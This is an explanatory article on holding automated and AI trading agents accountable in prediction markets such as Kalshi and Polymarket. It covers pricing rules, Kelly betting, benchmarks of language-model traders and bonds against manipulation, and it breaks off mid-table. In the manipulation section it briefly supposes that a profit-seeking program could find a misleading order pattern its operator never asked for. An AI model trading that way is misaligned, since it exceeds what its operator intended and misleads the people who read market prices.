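# Accountability mechanisms for automated traders in prediction markets

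## Automated traders and what it means to hold them accountable

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as election results, central bank rate cuts, or the number of cars Tesla delivers in a quarter. Brokers in New York openly handled election bets from the 1880s to the 1940s. The best-known venues today are Kalshi, an American exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and Polymarket, an offshore platform that settles its trades on a blockchain. In the 2024 presidential race, Polymarket's main market handled roughly $3.6 billion in trades. Kalshi's market, which opened only a month before the vote, handled more than $250 million.

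Newspapers, investors and officials read prediction market prices as forecasts, so it matters who sets them. Some traders are automated, meaning they are programs that place orders without a person approving each one. The operator of an automated trader is the person or firm that runs it and supplies its money. When an automated trader moves a price in the wrong direction, accountability means finding someone to answer for the trade even though no person decided to make it.

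### Event contracts and their prices

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract on a candidate's victory costs 60 cents. The buyer makes 40 cents if the candidate wins and loses 60 cents otherwise. Ignoring fees, a buyer who makes 100 such purchases breaks even if 60 of them pay out, because 60 gains of 40 cents equal 40 losses of 60 cents.

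This is why people read the price as a probability. A trader who puts the candidate's chance at 70% expects to gain 10 cents per contract and has a reason to buy. Another who puts it at 50% expects a buyer to lose 10 cents and has a reason to sell. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so it settles where the money on the two sides balances.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, use the benchmark that the price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by the dollars each commits. This is an approximation, and they caution that the true relation depends on how beliefs and stakes vary across traders. Under the benchmark, one account with a million dollars counts as much as a thousand accounts with a thousand dollars each, so an error by a single large account can make the price wrong.

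### Two ways to trade

Most large venues use an order book, which is a list of standing offers. If one trader offers to sell at 61 cents and another offers to buy at 59, no trade happens until someone accepts an offer. The trader who made the standing offer is the maker, and the one who accepts it is the taker. A large purchase uses up the cheapest offers and then moves on to more expensive ones, which raises the price. In a thin market, one with few traders or little money, even a small order moves the price.

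*Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how Polymarket matches orders on its own computers and then records the settlement on the blockchain. Each question has a YES contract and a NO contract. One of the two must pay $1, so YES at 60 cents is equivalent to NO at 40 cents, and a user can exchange a dollar for one of each contract or exchange the pair for a dollar.

An automated market maker uses a fixed rule, rather than standing offers, to quote a price for any purchase or sale at any hour. It trades from a pool of money provided by a sponsor. Each purchase of YES raises the price of the next one, and each sale lowers it. Traders can always buy or sell, even on a question nobody else is watching, but this comes at the sponsor's expense because well-informed traders take money out of the pool. Automated market makers are easily confused with the market-making programs that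 trade on order books. An automated market maker is part of the venue and follows a published rule, while a market-making program belongs to a trader, who can change or withdraw its offers at any moment.

### Kinds of automated trader

A market-making program keeps two offers in the order book, such as one to buy at 59 cents and one to sell at 61, and earns the 2-cent difference when other traders accept both. It doesn't need a confident forecast of the event. Its main risk is that a trader sees news first and buys a contract for 61 cents that is now worth 80. Market makers use software because they need to update their offers quickly.

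Arbitrage programs look for inconsistent prices. If YES costs 57 cents on one exchange and NO on the same question costs 40 cents on another, a program that buys both pays 97 cents for a guaranteed dollar, provided both exchanges settle the question the same way. Such gaps can last. Crane and Strumpf found that in the final month of the 2024 campaign, Polymarket's price for a Trump victory averaged 59.5%, 2.4 percentage points above Kalshi's. Fees absorb part of such a gap, and Polymarket was formally closed to American customers, so not everyone who saw the gap could trade on it.

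AI forecasting agents use a language model to research a question, estimate a probability and trade on that estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the research step, based on a trial of a system built by the forecasting company FutureSearch. The usual design is a commercial model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long series of searches and prompts. The blogger asked the FutureSearch system for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with a page of reasons about the number of cold viruses and the cost of refitting buildings. A trading agent also compares its estimate with the market price, and buys or sells if the difference looks large enough.

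The research can be much simpler. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for bots, gives its in-house bots a news summary and a short prompt. The prompt tells the model to write down the time left until the outcome is known, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No, and one that ends in Yes before giving a probability. Either way, the agent leaves written reasons, which a market-making program does not.

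### How much of the trading is automated

Nobody outside the exchanges can count the trading programs directly. The best available evidence of automated trading is that very few accounts do most of the trading. Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf anonymised records of its election markets from 4 October to 5 November 2024, and they sorted the users by number of trades.

| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of gross dollar volume | Share of dollars spent on purchases |
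|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 13.4% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 22.0% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 24.5% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 38.9% |

Users with more than 5,000 trades made up 0.2% of all users and accounted for 78.7% of dollar volume, counting both purchases and sales. Their share falls to about 39% in the last column, which is calculated from the paper's purchase totals in markets that could be classified by party. The higher figure should therefore be quoted with its measure. On either measure, a very small fraction of users supplies a very large part of the money.

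Five thousand trades in 33 days is about 150 a day, or one every nine and a half minutes around the clock. Crane and Strumpf write that a user at this level is watching the market continuously "or trading by algorithm", and they don't say which. They are right to leave this open, because trade counts are an unreliable sign of automation. A person can place large orders that the exchange fills in many small pieces, and the total climbs quickly if each piece counts as a trade. An AI forecasting agent that trades twice a day would make only 66 trades in the same period, which would put it in the same row of the table as a human who trades as a hobby.

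Polymarket's records cover a longer period and show a similar pattern. Qin and Yang analysed its blockchain archive from November 2022 to April 2026 and found that the top 1% of maker addresses, about 12,000, held 84.1% of maker-side volume. The top 1% of takers held 69.7% of taker-side volume. Supplying standing offers is therefore more concentrated than accepting them, as one would expect if it takes fast software and a lot of capital. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, extended the count to August 2026 and attributed 79.2% of all participation to 1% of wallets. Most of their trades come from the same archive, so their result is not independent confirmation. They also warn against drawing conclusions about an owner's skill or private information from a wallet's central place in the network alone, and the same caution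 applies to conclusions about software.

One person can also control several addresses. During the 2024 campaign, one trader used several Polymarket accounts to build a position on Trump that press reports put at more than $30 million. Concentration by operator may well be higher than concentration by address, and how much higher depends on identity rules, which vary by venue.

Claims about AI agents in particular are weaker still. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting start-up Preseen predicts that AI systems will soon dominate Kalshi and Polymarket, while a co-founder of its competitor Mantic says only that AI forecasts are probably already having a small impact on trading. Both men sell such forecasts, and neither gives a measured share of trading. Any vendor's figure for the proportion of wallets controlled by AI is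 best treated as unverified, because the blockchain records an address and a trade but not whether a person, a simple script or a language model chose the trade.

### How well AI systems forecast in late 2026

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as strong human forecasters. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best. Against ten professionals on 99 questions in spring 2026, a team of top bots scored 1.25 points lower, a gap that Metaculus could not distinguish from zero; a year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual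 bot. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes the broader claim that AI has probably matched "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, on the institute's own running benchmark. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, fairly objects that the human scores on that benchmark date from a single exercise in 2024.

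A trader has to beat the market price, which is harder than matching an expert. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the test gives the forecaster the current price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post with linked code, recomputed the scores on those questions as of 11 August. Of 527 forecasters tested, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. An agent can match an expert and still have no information to add to a market, although a few operators, including FutureSearch, report profits from live trading.

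### Four requirements

An automated trader is accountable to the extent that its trades can be traced to someone, the reasons for them can be demanded, its misconduct is penalized and its errors are corrected. A trader can meet only some of these conditions. For example, a well-documented agent with a named operator is not accountable in any useful sense if the exchange never reviews the documentation.

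Holding an automated trader accountable starts with tracing it to its operator, because software owns nothing and cannot pay a fine. Kalshi could tell researchers which zip code each trader lived in, but Polymarket's public record shows only pseudonymous addresses, and an operator can open another address.

Reasons matter because results are a poor guide to the quality of a forecast. Crane and Strumpf give an example from 2024. After the Democratic convention in late August, Nate Silver's election model, Silver Bulletin, drifted towards Trump for two weeks and then back, while no market price or competing model did the same. Silver explained that the model assumed Harris would get a temporary rise in the polls after the convention and lowered her averages by one or two points to allow for it. Her polls had not risen, so the model counted flat polls against her. Trump went on to win, so anyone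 who looked only at the outcome would have given the model credit for a mistake that Silver's explanation revealed.

A penalty for misconduct has to go beyond the ordinary risk of losing money on a trade. Suppose an operator spends $20,000 pushing up a candidate's price to get a headline. The operator may see the trading loss as a cheap way to buy that headline. To be deterred, the operator must also risk losing money deposited in advance, access to the exchange or a court case.

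A market can correct a price without correcting the trader that caused the error. Other traders may fix a bad price within minutes, while the program responsible repeats the error in the next market. A person who misjudges a type of question does so a few times a week, but a program can do it on every open contract of that type until its money runs out or its operator notices.

### Bad luck, systematic error and manipulation

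A losing trade may come from any of these, and the right response differs for each.

Losses due to bad luck call for no response. Suppose an agent buys 100 contracts with independent outcomes and gives each a 70% chance of paying out. If its estimates are right, it will win about 70, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Winning 62 would be disappointing but ordinary, while winning 50 would be more than four standard deviations below expectation, too far for luck to be a sensible explanation. Contracts on fifty states in one election tend to go wrong together, so they give an examiner much less evidence than fifty unrelated contracts would. An exchange that punished operators for ordinary losses would encourage them to copy the market price and avoid hard questions, which would defeat the purpose of having them there.

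Systematic error recurs in the same direction and can be too small to see in any one trade. Qin and Yang's archive contains 19 million trades at prices between 20 and 30 cents in markets that have since settled. On average, those contracts paid about a third of a cent less than they cost, while contracts priced between 80 and 90 cents paid about one cent more than they cost. This pattern fits bettors' long-known habit of overpaying for unlikely outcomes. Nobody has cheated, so there is nobody to punish. The remedy is to measure the error and then change the forecasts, or for other traders to bet against it.

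Manipulation is trading or other action meant to make a price, a volume figure or a settlement misleading, and it calls for penalties. It is difficult to identify because it depends on intent, which trades alone may not reveal. When the large Trump position appeared on Polymarket in October 2024, the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested to the *Wall Street Journal* that manipulation was the likely cause of the high price. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later because the trader's identity and motive had become known, though the trades themselves had not changed. Motive is harder to judge with an automated trader, because a program built only to make money may find a profitable but misleading pattern of orders that its operator never asked for.

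## Money at risk: how trading losses discipline a forecaster

A trader who buys a YES contract for 60 cents pays before anyone knows the outcome. If the event doesn't happen, the trader loses the 60 cents, and nobody has to find the trader, prove fault or collect a fine. This makes trading losses an easy penalty to enforce. Unlucky traders lose money as well as careless ones, but over many trades a poor forecaster should lose more than a good one. How much more depends on the rule that sets the price, the share of its money the trader stakes, and what happens to its account after a loss.

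### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Some automated market makers follow a formula that sets exactly how much money a wrong forecast loses. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes this formula as a cross between a scoring rule, which pays one person according to the accuracy of a stated probability, and a betting market, which produces a single estimate from a group.

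Let y be the number of YES shares the market maker has sold so far and n the number of NO shares. Each share pays $1 if it turns out right. The market maker keeps a running total called the cost function:

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and b is a number that the sponsor chooses at the start. A buyer pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The price of the next sliver of a YES share is the rate at which C rises with y:

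p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

When the market maker has sold equal numbers of YES and NO shares, the price of a YES share is 0.50. The price rises towards 1 as the surplus of YES sales over NO sales grows. With a larger b, a trader must buy more shares to move the price by the same amount.

With b = 100 and a starting price of 0.50, a trader who wants to raise the price to 0.60 must buy 100 × ln(0.60/0.40) = 40.55 YES shares. The trader pays the increase in C, which is $22.31, or about 55 cents a share. If the event happens, the shares pay $40.55 and the trader makes $18.23. If it doesn't, the trader loses $22.31.

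If the true chance of the event is 60%, the purchase's ten-point price move is justified, and the trader's expected gain from the market maker is 0.6 × 18.23 − 0.4 × 22.31, or $2.01. If the true chance is 50%, the move is unjustified, and the trader has an expected loss of $2.04 to the market maker.

A risk-neutral trader, one that cares only about the average result in dollars, does best by moving the price to the probability it believes and stopping there. Each additional small fraction of a share costs less than the trader expects it to pay out while the price is below that probability, and more once the price is above it. The table shows the results, in dollars, for a trader that starts at a price of 0.50 and correctly believes the chance is 60%.

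| Price after purchase | YES shares bought | Loss if the event fails | Profit if it happens | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20.07 | 10.54 | 9.53 | +1.50 |
| 0.60 | 40.55 | 22.31 | 18.23 | +2.01 |
| 0.65 | 61.90 | 35.67 | 26.24 | +1.47 |
| 0.70 | 84.73 | 51.08 | 33.65 | −0.24 |

In general, a trader who moves the price from p0 to p earns b ln(p/p0) if the event happens and b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0)) if it doesn't. If the trader believes the event has probability q, their expected profit changes with p at the rate b[q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p)]. This rate is positive when p is below q, zero at q and negative above it, so expected profit is highest when the trader moves the price to q.

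The proof leaves out some motives. A cautious trader will stop trading before the price reaches its own probability estimate. A trader that plans to trade again later, or that gains from a misleading headline, may leave the price at some other level.

The profit formula also shows how a sponsor can afford to pay a crowd. If one trader moves the price from 0.50 to 0.60 and another moves it to 0.70, together they make what a single trader would have made by moving it straight to 0.70. The sponsor's bill depends only on where the price starts and ends. With b = 100 and a starting price of 0.50, it cannot exceed 100 × ln 2, or $69.31. Hanson points out in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that the rule works as a simple scoring rule in thin markets. An AI forecasting agent that is the only trader on a question still makes money when it is accurate and loses money when it is wrong.

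The sponsor decides how much it pays. With b = 10, the mistaken trader in the example loses $2.23 instead of $22.31. A sponsor who wants traders to lose more for their errors must also risk losing more money to good forecasters.

Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, so a trader wins money from other traders rather than from a sponsor. The incentive is much the same, since a trader expects to profit by buying as long as the cheapest offer is below their estimate of the contract's value, but fees weaken it. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) models Kalshi's fee for accepting an offer as 7% × price × (1 − price), which comes to 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. A trader who thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 51 cents therefore has no reason to accept the offer, and errors of that size can persist.

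### How losses shift influence between traders

A loss also affects later prices, because the loser has less money to bet with. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) works out how quickly this happens if every trader follows the Kelly rule, which is to stake the fraction of wealth that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. For a trader who believes the chance is p and can buy at price m, that fraction is (p − m)/(1 − m), so a bigger disagreement with the market justifies a bigger bet.

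Suppose two Kelly bettors have $100 each, and one believes the chance of YES is 0.7 while the other believes it is 0.5. Their bets balance at a price of 60 cents. At that price, the first bettor stakes 0.1/0.4 of its wealth, or $25, on YES, and the second stakes $16.67 on NO at 40 cents, so each gets 41.67 contracts. With any number of Kelly bettors, the balancing price is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. Crane and Strumpf's benchmark for election markets has the same form.

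If the event happens, the 0.7 bettor ends up with $116.67, or 1.167 times its starting wealth. If it doesn't, the bettor ends up with $75, or 0.75 times its starting wealth. Each multiplier is the probability the bettor gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the market gave it, which is 0.7/0.6 in the first case and 0.3/0.4 in the second.

Suppose the true chance is 0.5 and the two bet round after round. Whatever the price, the ratio of the 0.7 bettor's wealth to its rival's is multiplied by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 when the event happens and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 when it doesn't. One round of each multiplies the ratio by 0.84. If the event happens in half the rounds, as it does on average, the ratio halves about every 8 rounds, and the price drops from 0.60 to about 0.567 after 8 rounds, 0.54 after 16 and 0.522 after 24.

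Trading losses can make a market's price more accurate even if no bettor changes its mind, because money moves to the bettors with more accurate beliefs. This matters for software that may never learn from a loss. Beygelzimer and colleagues show the effect in a simulation of 100 bettors with random, fixed beliefs. The event happened in 10 of 15 rounds, and the richest bettors at the end were those who believed its chance was close to two thirds.

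They also prove a bound that holds for any sequence of outcomes. Each forecast's score is ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Over all rounds, the market's total score can exceed the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the money. With 100 equally rich traders, the limit is about 4.6, however many rounds they play. The proof uses the fact that money only moves between traders, so no trader's share can exceed 100%.

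This is a strong result, but its guarantee is narrower than it seems. It compares the price only with the best trader present, so it gives no protection if all the traders make the same mistake. It also rests on the assumption that nobody brings in new money.

The process is also slow when errors are modest. In the two-bettor example, the 0.7 bettor is 20 points off and still has a 36% chance of being richer than the other after 8 rounds, and a 6% chance after 50. If its belief were 0.55 instead, its relative wealth would take about 138 rounds to halve. A program with a five-point bias could therefore trade for a long time before its losses revealed the bias.

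Wealth shifts between traders even more slowly when they stake less than the Kelly fraction. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fixed part λ of the Kelly amount is equivalent to full Kelly betting with a belief of λp + (1 − λ)m, a weighted average of the trader's own estimate p and the market price m. In their simulation with λ = 0.2, wealth was more evenly spread after 150 rounds than under full Kelly betting, and the price swung with recent outcomes instead of settling near the true probability.

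### Six models with $10,000 each

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of AI agents with real money. It gave each of six language models $10,000 to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its positions and its recent results. It could search the web, write notes for later cycles and place trades. All six had the same instructions, which told them to maximize profit, and the same list of 29 market series. They could not borrow or obtain new capital, and no human overrode their trades.

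From 9 February the models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could choose among all the available markets.

| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return to 14 February | Kalshi return, full period | Settled Kalshi positions that made money | Polymarket return from 9 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −7.2% | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 checkpoint | 424 | −4.4% | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.85% |
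| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −11.9% | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −7.2% | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −25.3% | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −26.8% | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.00% (no trades) |

Every model lost money on Kalshi. Some of the loss came from trading costs rather than forecasting errors. The difference between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents, and the models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement. A model that buys at 50 cents and can only sell at 48 is immediately down 2 cents, even if its forecast is perfect.

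The results are also better evidence about weather forecasting than about forecasting in general, because weather markets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. All six models bet on much the same temperatures over the same weeks, so their losses are not six independent pieces of evidence.

The average Polymarket loss was 1.1%, or 1.4% without the model that never traded. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% over the same four weeks. That figure is hard to reconcile with their account values, which imply a pooled loss of about 12% between 14 February and 9 March. Even so, the models lost much less on Polymarket. The experiment can't show whether they chose better markets there, found better prices or traded less.

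No model could put more than 15% of its account value into one market, so that a single bad bet would not end the trial. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the drawback with the example of a model that correctly estimates a 90% chance for a contract priced at 60 cents. The Kelly formula would have it stake 75% of its money, five times what the cap allowed. The cap limits both what good forecasters can win and what bad ones can lose, so money moves more slowly from bad forecasters to good ones.

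The cap also did not prevent large losses on related bets. The Grok 4.20 checkpoint was up 15.5% on 6 February, but five days later it lost 9% of its account in a single session when several correlated positions settled against it.

A second group of four newer models joined for the last three days with simulated money. GPT-5.4 gained 1.22% on Kalshi from 5 trades, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.11% from 46, GLM-5 lost 4.09% from 12, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no Kalshi trades but gained 6.02% on Polymarket. These results are very weak evidence of trading skill, partly because the simulation filled every order, while live orders often failed because nobody would take the other side. Three days is also far too short a test. The Grok 4.20 checkpoint looked successful for more than three weeks but finished down 20%.

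### Later tests

Newer models have not clearly done better, though the later evidence comes from simulated trades. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) collected web search results every two days for 150 Polymarket and Kalshi questions, starting on 14 September 2026. It gave the saved results to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all released before the questions opened, so their training data could not have included the outcomes.

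The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.217 and 0.244 on their final forecasts for each question, and the market price scored 0.176.

The models also did poorly at trading. Under one strategy, each model bought a dollar's worth of the side its forecast favoured whenever that forecast was more than five points from the market price. All four lost money if they sold at the next forecast date, three of them by a statistically significant amount, because prices tended to move away from the model's forecast. Holding to settlement reduced the losses but did not produce a profit.

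Tao and colleagues also showed Gemini the market price and let it choose its own trades. Gemini moved its forecasts about halfway to the price, much as a bettor with λ = 0.5 would. The forecasts improved but were still less accurate than the price, and its trades made no significant profit. Even a blend of model and market forecasts weighted towards the market did worse than the market alone, so the best value of λ for these models on these questions was probably close to zero.

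Some of the four models come from their developers' cheaper lines, and all four relied on search results that someone else had collected. A well-funded operator with a stronger model and its own data might do better.

An older trial, *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), found a wider range of results. It had 21 models manage simulated portfolios at live prices for 50 trading days in autumn 2025. Returns on Polymarket ranged from −57.6% to +20.5%, and only four models made money there, though all 21 made money on American stocks over the same period. Success in one market did not predict success in the other, and models that ranked higher on a popular chatbot leaderboard tended to do worse on Polymarket.

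### What a loss can change

A human who loses $3,000 feels it and usually changes their behavior, but a losing trade doesn't change a language model's weights. The loss can affect the agent's later trades only if it leaves the agent with less money, someone retrains the model, or the operator intervenes.

Losses reduce the size of the positions a trader can take, even if nobody is monitoring it, but the effect is mild. The worst performer in Prediction Arena had $6,925 left after 57 days. Its largest permitted position had fallen from $1,500 to about $1,040, so it could still make the same mistakes at more than two thirds of the original size.

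Retraining could remove the error itself, but most operators rent a model from a developer, who may never learn of a loss in one customer's trading account. An operator who wants the model to learn from its trades has to collect the outcomes and pay for the training.

The operator can also change the agent's instructions. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), a study of stock trading, found that adding a single rule about holding cash cut the share of money a GPT-based agent kept in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, and the effect appeared in all six comparisons. An operator who notices that an agent bets too much can probably fix this by adding a sentence to its instructions.

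Fixing poor judgement is harder. Prediction Arena's prompts included a running summary of each model's losing patterns, with advice to avoid them, but all six models kept losing in the final 23 days. There was no comparison group without the summary, so it may have helped a little. Notes can also preserve a mistake. Before Norway's central bank raised interest rates in September 2026, all four models in ForecastGym kept writing notes that stressed falling inflation, and they lowered their forecasts of a rise while the market price went up.

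*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) makes a general case against relying on penalties. Financial incentives work on people because people want money for themselves. AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so a fine deters them only if someone has designed their objective to account for fines. That could create a conflict of interest between an agent that cares about its own funds and the person it works for. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, because AI agents often cause harm by being unable to do the task rather than through disloyalty, as human agents tend to.

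For trading losses, the party to deter seems to be the operator, who owns the money, chooses the model and can switch it off. It doesn't matter that the software is indifferent to losing $3,000 if its operator isn't. Kolt acknowledges versions of this point in footnotes, noting that corporations also lack feelings that a penalty could hurt, and that the companies that produce AI systems may be very sensitive to damage to their reputations.

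Kolt's point about competence still holds. The models in Prediction Arena had clear instructions to make a profit and lost anyway, so a stronger motive would not have helped. A loss can lead an operator to stop an agent or spend money on improving it, but it doesn't show whether the search results, the probability estimate or the bet size was at fault.

### Operators who don't feel the loss

Trading losses deter an operator only if the operator bears them and can't easily ignore them. The simplest way to avoid this discipline is to keep refilling the account. If both Kelly bettors in the earlier example start every round with $100, the price stays at 0.60 indefinitely, even though the true chance is 0.50. Keeping it there costs the 0.7 bettor's operator an average of $4.17 a round, which a firm with outside funding might treat as a research or marketing expense. The price is no longer guaranteed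 to track the best trader, because that guarantee depended on nobody adding money.

Losses can also fall on someone who didn't build the agent. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers a cryptocurrency platform where 3,505 agents, all running the same language model, traded their users' money for 21 days. Neither this group nor a later one in the study showed any skill at predicting which way prices would move. When a user in such an arrangement loses everything, the model stays the same and keeps trading for the other users. The platform has a reason to fix the model only if enough users leave.

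Limited liability can turn a bad bet into a good one for the person who places it. Suppose the owner of a small company puts in $1,000, borrows another $9,000 and spends all $10,000 on contracts at 60 cents that have a 50% chance of paying out. If the contracts pay out, the company repays the loan and the owner keeps a profit of $6,667. If they don't, the company goes bankrupt and the owner loses only the original $1,000.

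| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | +$6,667 | −$1,000 | +$2,833 |
| Lender (ignoring interest) | $0 | −$9,000 | −$4,500 |
| Together | +$6,667 | −$10,000 | −$1,667 |

The bet is bad overall, but the owner has an incentive to make it, and the purchase pushes the price further from the truth. A manager who takes a share of investors' profits but none of their losses has a similar incentive. So does a firm that starts a hundred agents with small accounts and advertises the one that got lucky. Paying in advance protects the exchange and the winning traders in all these cases, but it doesn't ensure that the person who chose the bet bears the loss. A bond posted from the operator's own money is one possible remedy.

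### Why profit is a poor measure of accuracy

An operator deciding whether to keep an agent will probably look at its profit first. Profit depends on forecasting skill, but also on several other things, including how much the agent trades. Arora and Malpani replayed four Kalshi events and gave each strategy $1,000 per event. A small language model lost 2.77% overall, while a program that traded at random lost 0.13%. The model lost less per contract than the random program (5.3 cents compared with 6.2), but it traded 2,077 contracts and the random program only 83.

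A simple price rule gained 1.67% on the same events without forecasting the outcomes, and almost all of that gain came from one volatile Bitcoin market.

The size and selection of bets also matter. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports a replay that kept the forecasts the same and changed only the rules for choosing, sizing and limiting trades. Those rules materially affected the results, although the sample was modest. Prediction Arena's results also show this effect. The Grok 4.20 checkpoint made money on 71.4% of its settled Polymarket positions but lost 1.85% overall, while GLM-4.7 almost broke even there despite making money on 10.5% of its positions.

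Luck also affects trading returns. When Wang repeated a stock-trading run with the same model and changed only the random seed, the final returns differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points. If prediction markets are at least as noisy, the half-point gap between the Grok 4.20 checkpoint and GPT-5.2 on Kalshi is not evidence that one trades better than the other, and the ranking of models a few points apart is unreliable.

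Distinguishing skill from luck takes many bets. Suppose an agent pays 60 cents for contracts that have a 65% chance of paying out $1. It makes an average of 5 cents a contract before fees, but the result of a single contract has a standard deviation of about 48 cents. The agent needs roughly 360 independent bets of equal size before its average profit would typically be two standard errors above zero. The six models in Prediction Arena settled about 117 Kalshi positions each, most of them on the weather.

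Scoring an agent's probabilities directly is a more sensitive test than looking at its trading results. In ForecastGym, 144 questions were enough to show that all four models forecast significantly worse than the market, but Gemini's trades on those same questions left it unclear whether the model could make money. An operator can score probabilities without risking any money, as long as the agent states a probability each time and someone records it.

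## Penalties beyond trading losses: bonds, forfeiture and exclusion

Trading losses don't deter a manipulator whose gain comes from outside the market, such as a favourable headline. A manipulator also may not lose money on the trades. In February 2026 George Santos, a former congressman, placed large Kalshi trades on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. He also made public statements about his plans, some of them false or misleading. According to Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026), his statements moved the price and he made $17,839.57.

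An exchange can penalize a trader's conduct whether or not the trade made money. It can fine or ban the trader afterwards, or require a bond, which is money the trader deposits in advance and forfeits for breaking a rule. Prediction markets already use fines and bans. Bonds for automated traders have only been proposed, although some markets require bonds from people who dispute a settlement.

### How a bond would work

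Suppose an exchange forbids operators from trading with themselves through two accounts, which makes a market look busier than it is. A bond could enforce the rule in seven steps:

1. The operator deposits money, say $50,000, before its program places an order. The exchange holds it, or a smart contract does (a program on a blockchain that releases money only under fixed conditions).
2. The exchange publishes the exact offence and the share of the bond it costs.
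3. Surveillance staff or another trader makes an accusation. An outside accuser puts up a smaller deposit, which discourages baseless claims.
4. The exchange and the operator produce order records and proof of who owns the accounts. An operator who misses the deadline loses the case, because otherwise it would pay to hide the evidence.
5. A person or a program compares the evidence with the rule and gives a ruling.
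6. If the operator broke the rule, the exchange takes the money or pays it to the traders who were harmed. When software does this automatically, the forfeiture is known as slashing.
7. The operator can appeal to someone who did not make the first ruling.

*Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) sketches a scheme in which trading agents would lock up tokens and lose some of them for manipulative trading. Repeat offenders would be temporarily blacklisted, and a panel of humans would review contested cases. Chaffer calls the proposal purely theoretical, and nobody has tested it.

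The exchange also has to decide when to return the bond. If an operator can close its account and collect the bond the next day, the bond deters only offences the exchange discovers within a day.

### How large the bond must be

Let G be the manipulator's gain, d the probability that the exchange detects and proves the offence, and B the bond. If the offender keeps the gain even when caught, the expected result of cheating is G − dB. Cheating loses money on average when

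B > G/d

If the exchange takes back the gain on detection, the offender keeps it only with probability 1 − d. The expected result is then (1 − d)G − dB, and the bond must satisfy

B > G(1 − d)/d

For a gain of $10,000 and a detection probability of 0.2, the bond must exceed $50,000 if a caught trader keeps the gain and $40,000 if the trader forfeits it. The difference always equals the gain. An exchange can take back trading profits but not outside benefits such as a favorable headline, so the larger bond is the right one for a manipulator who gains elsewhere.

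| Detection probability | Bond needed if the offender keeps $10,000 | Bond needed if the exchange takes it back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $200,000 | $190,000 |
| 0.2 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.5 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.8 | $12,500 | $2,500 |

Better detection allows a much smaller bond. The formulas assume the operator cares only about the average result, so a cautious operator would need less deterrence.

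Because automated traders can repeat an offence quickly, the gain in the formula should be everything the program could make before a ruling stops it. If a program commits the same $10,000 offence 20 times before anyone rules on it, and each instance has an independent 20% chance of detection, the exchange will almost certainly catch at least one. But the operator has gained $200,000 and can forfeit the bond only once. A $50,000 bond would be far too small, and about $202,000 would be needed.

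### Fines and bans in practice

The same reasoning applies to fines. If an offender who gains G must pay a total of T when caught, including any profit handed back, the payment deters only if d exceeds G/T. The table applies this test to four sanctions in three cases.

| Case | Trading gain | Total payment | Exclusion | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
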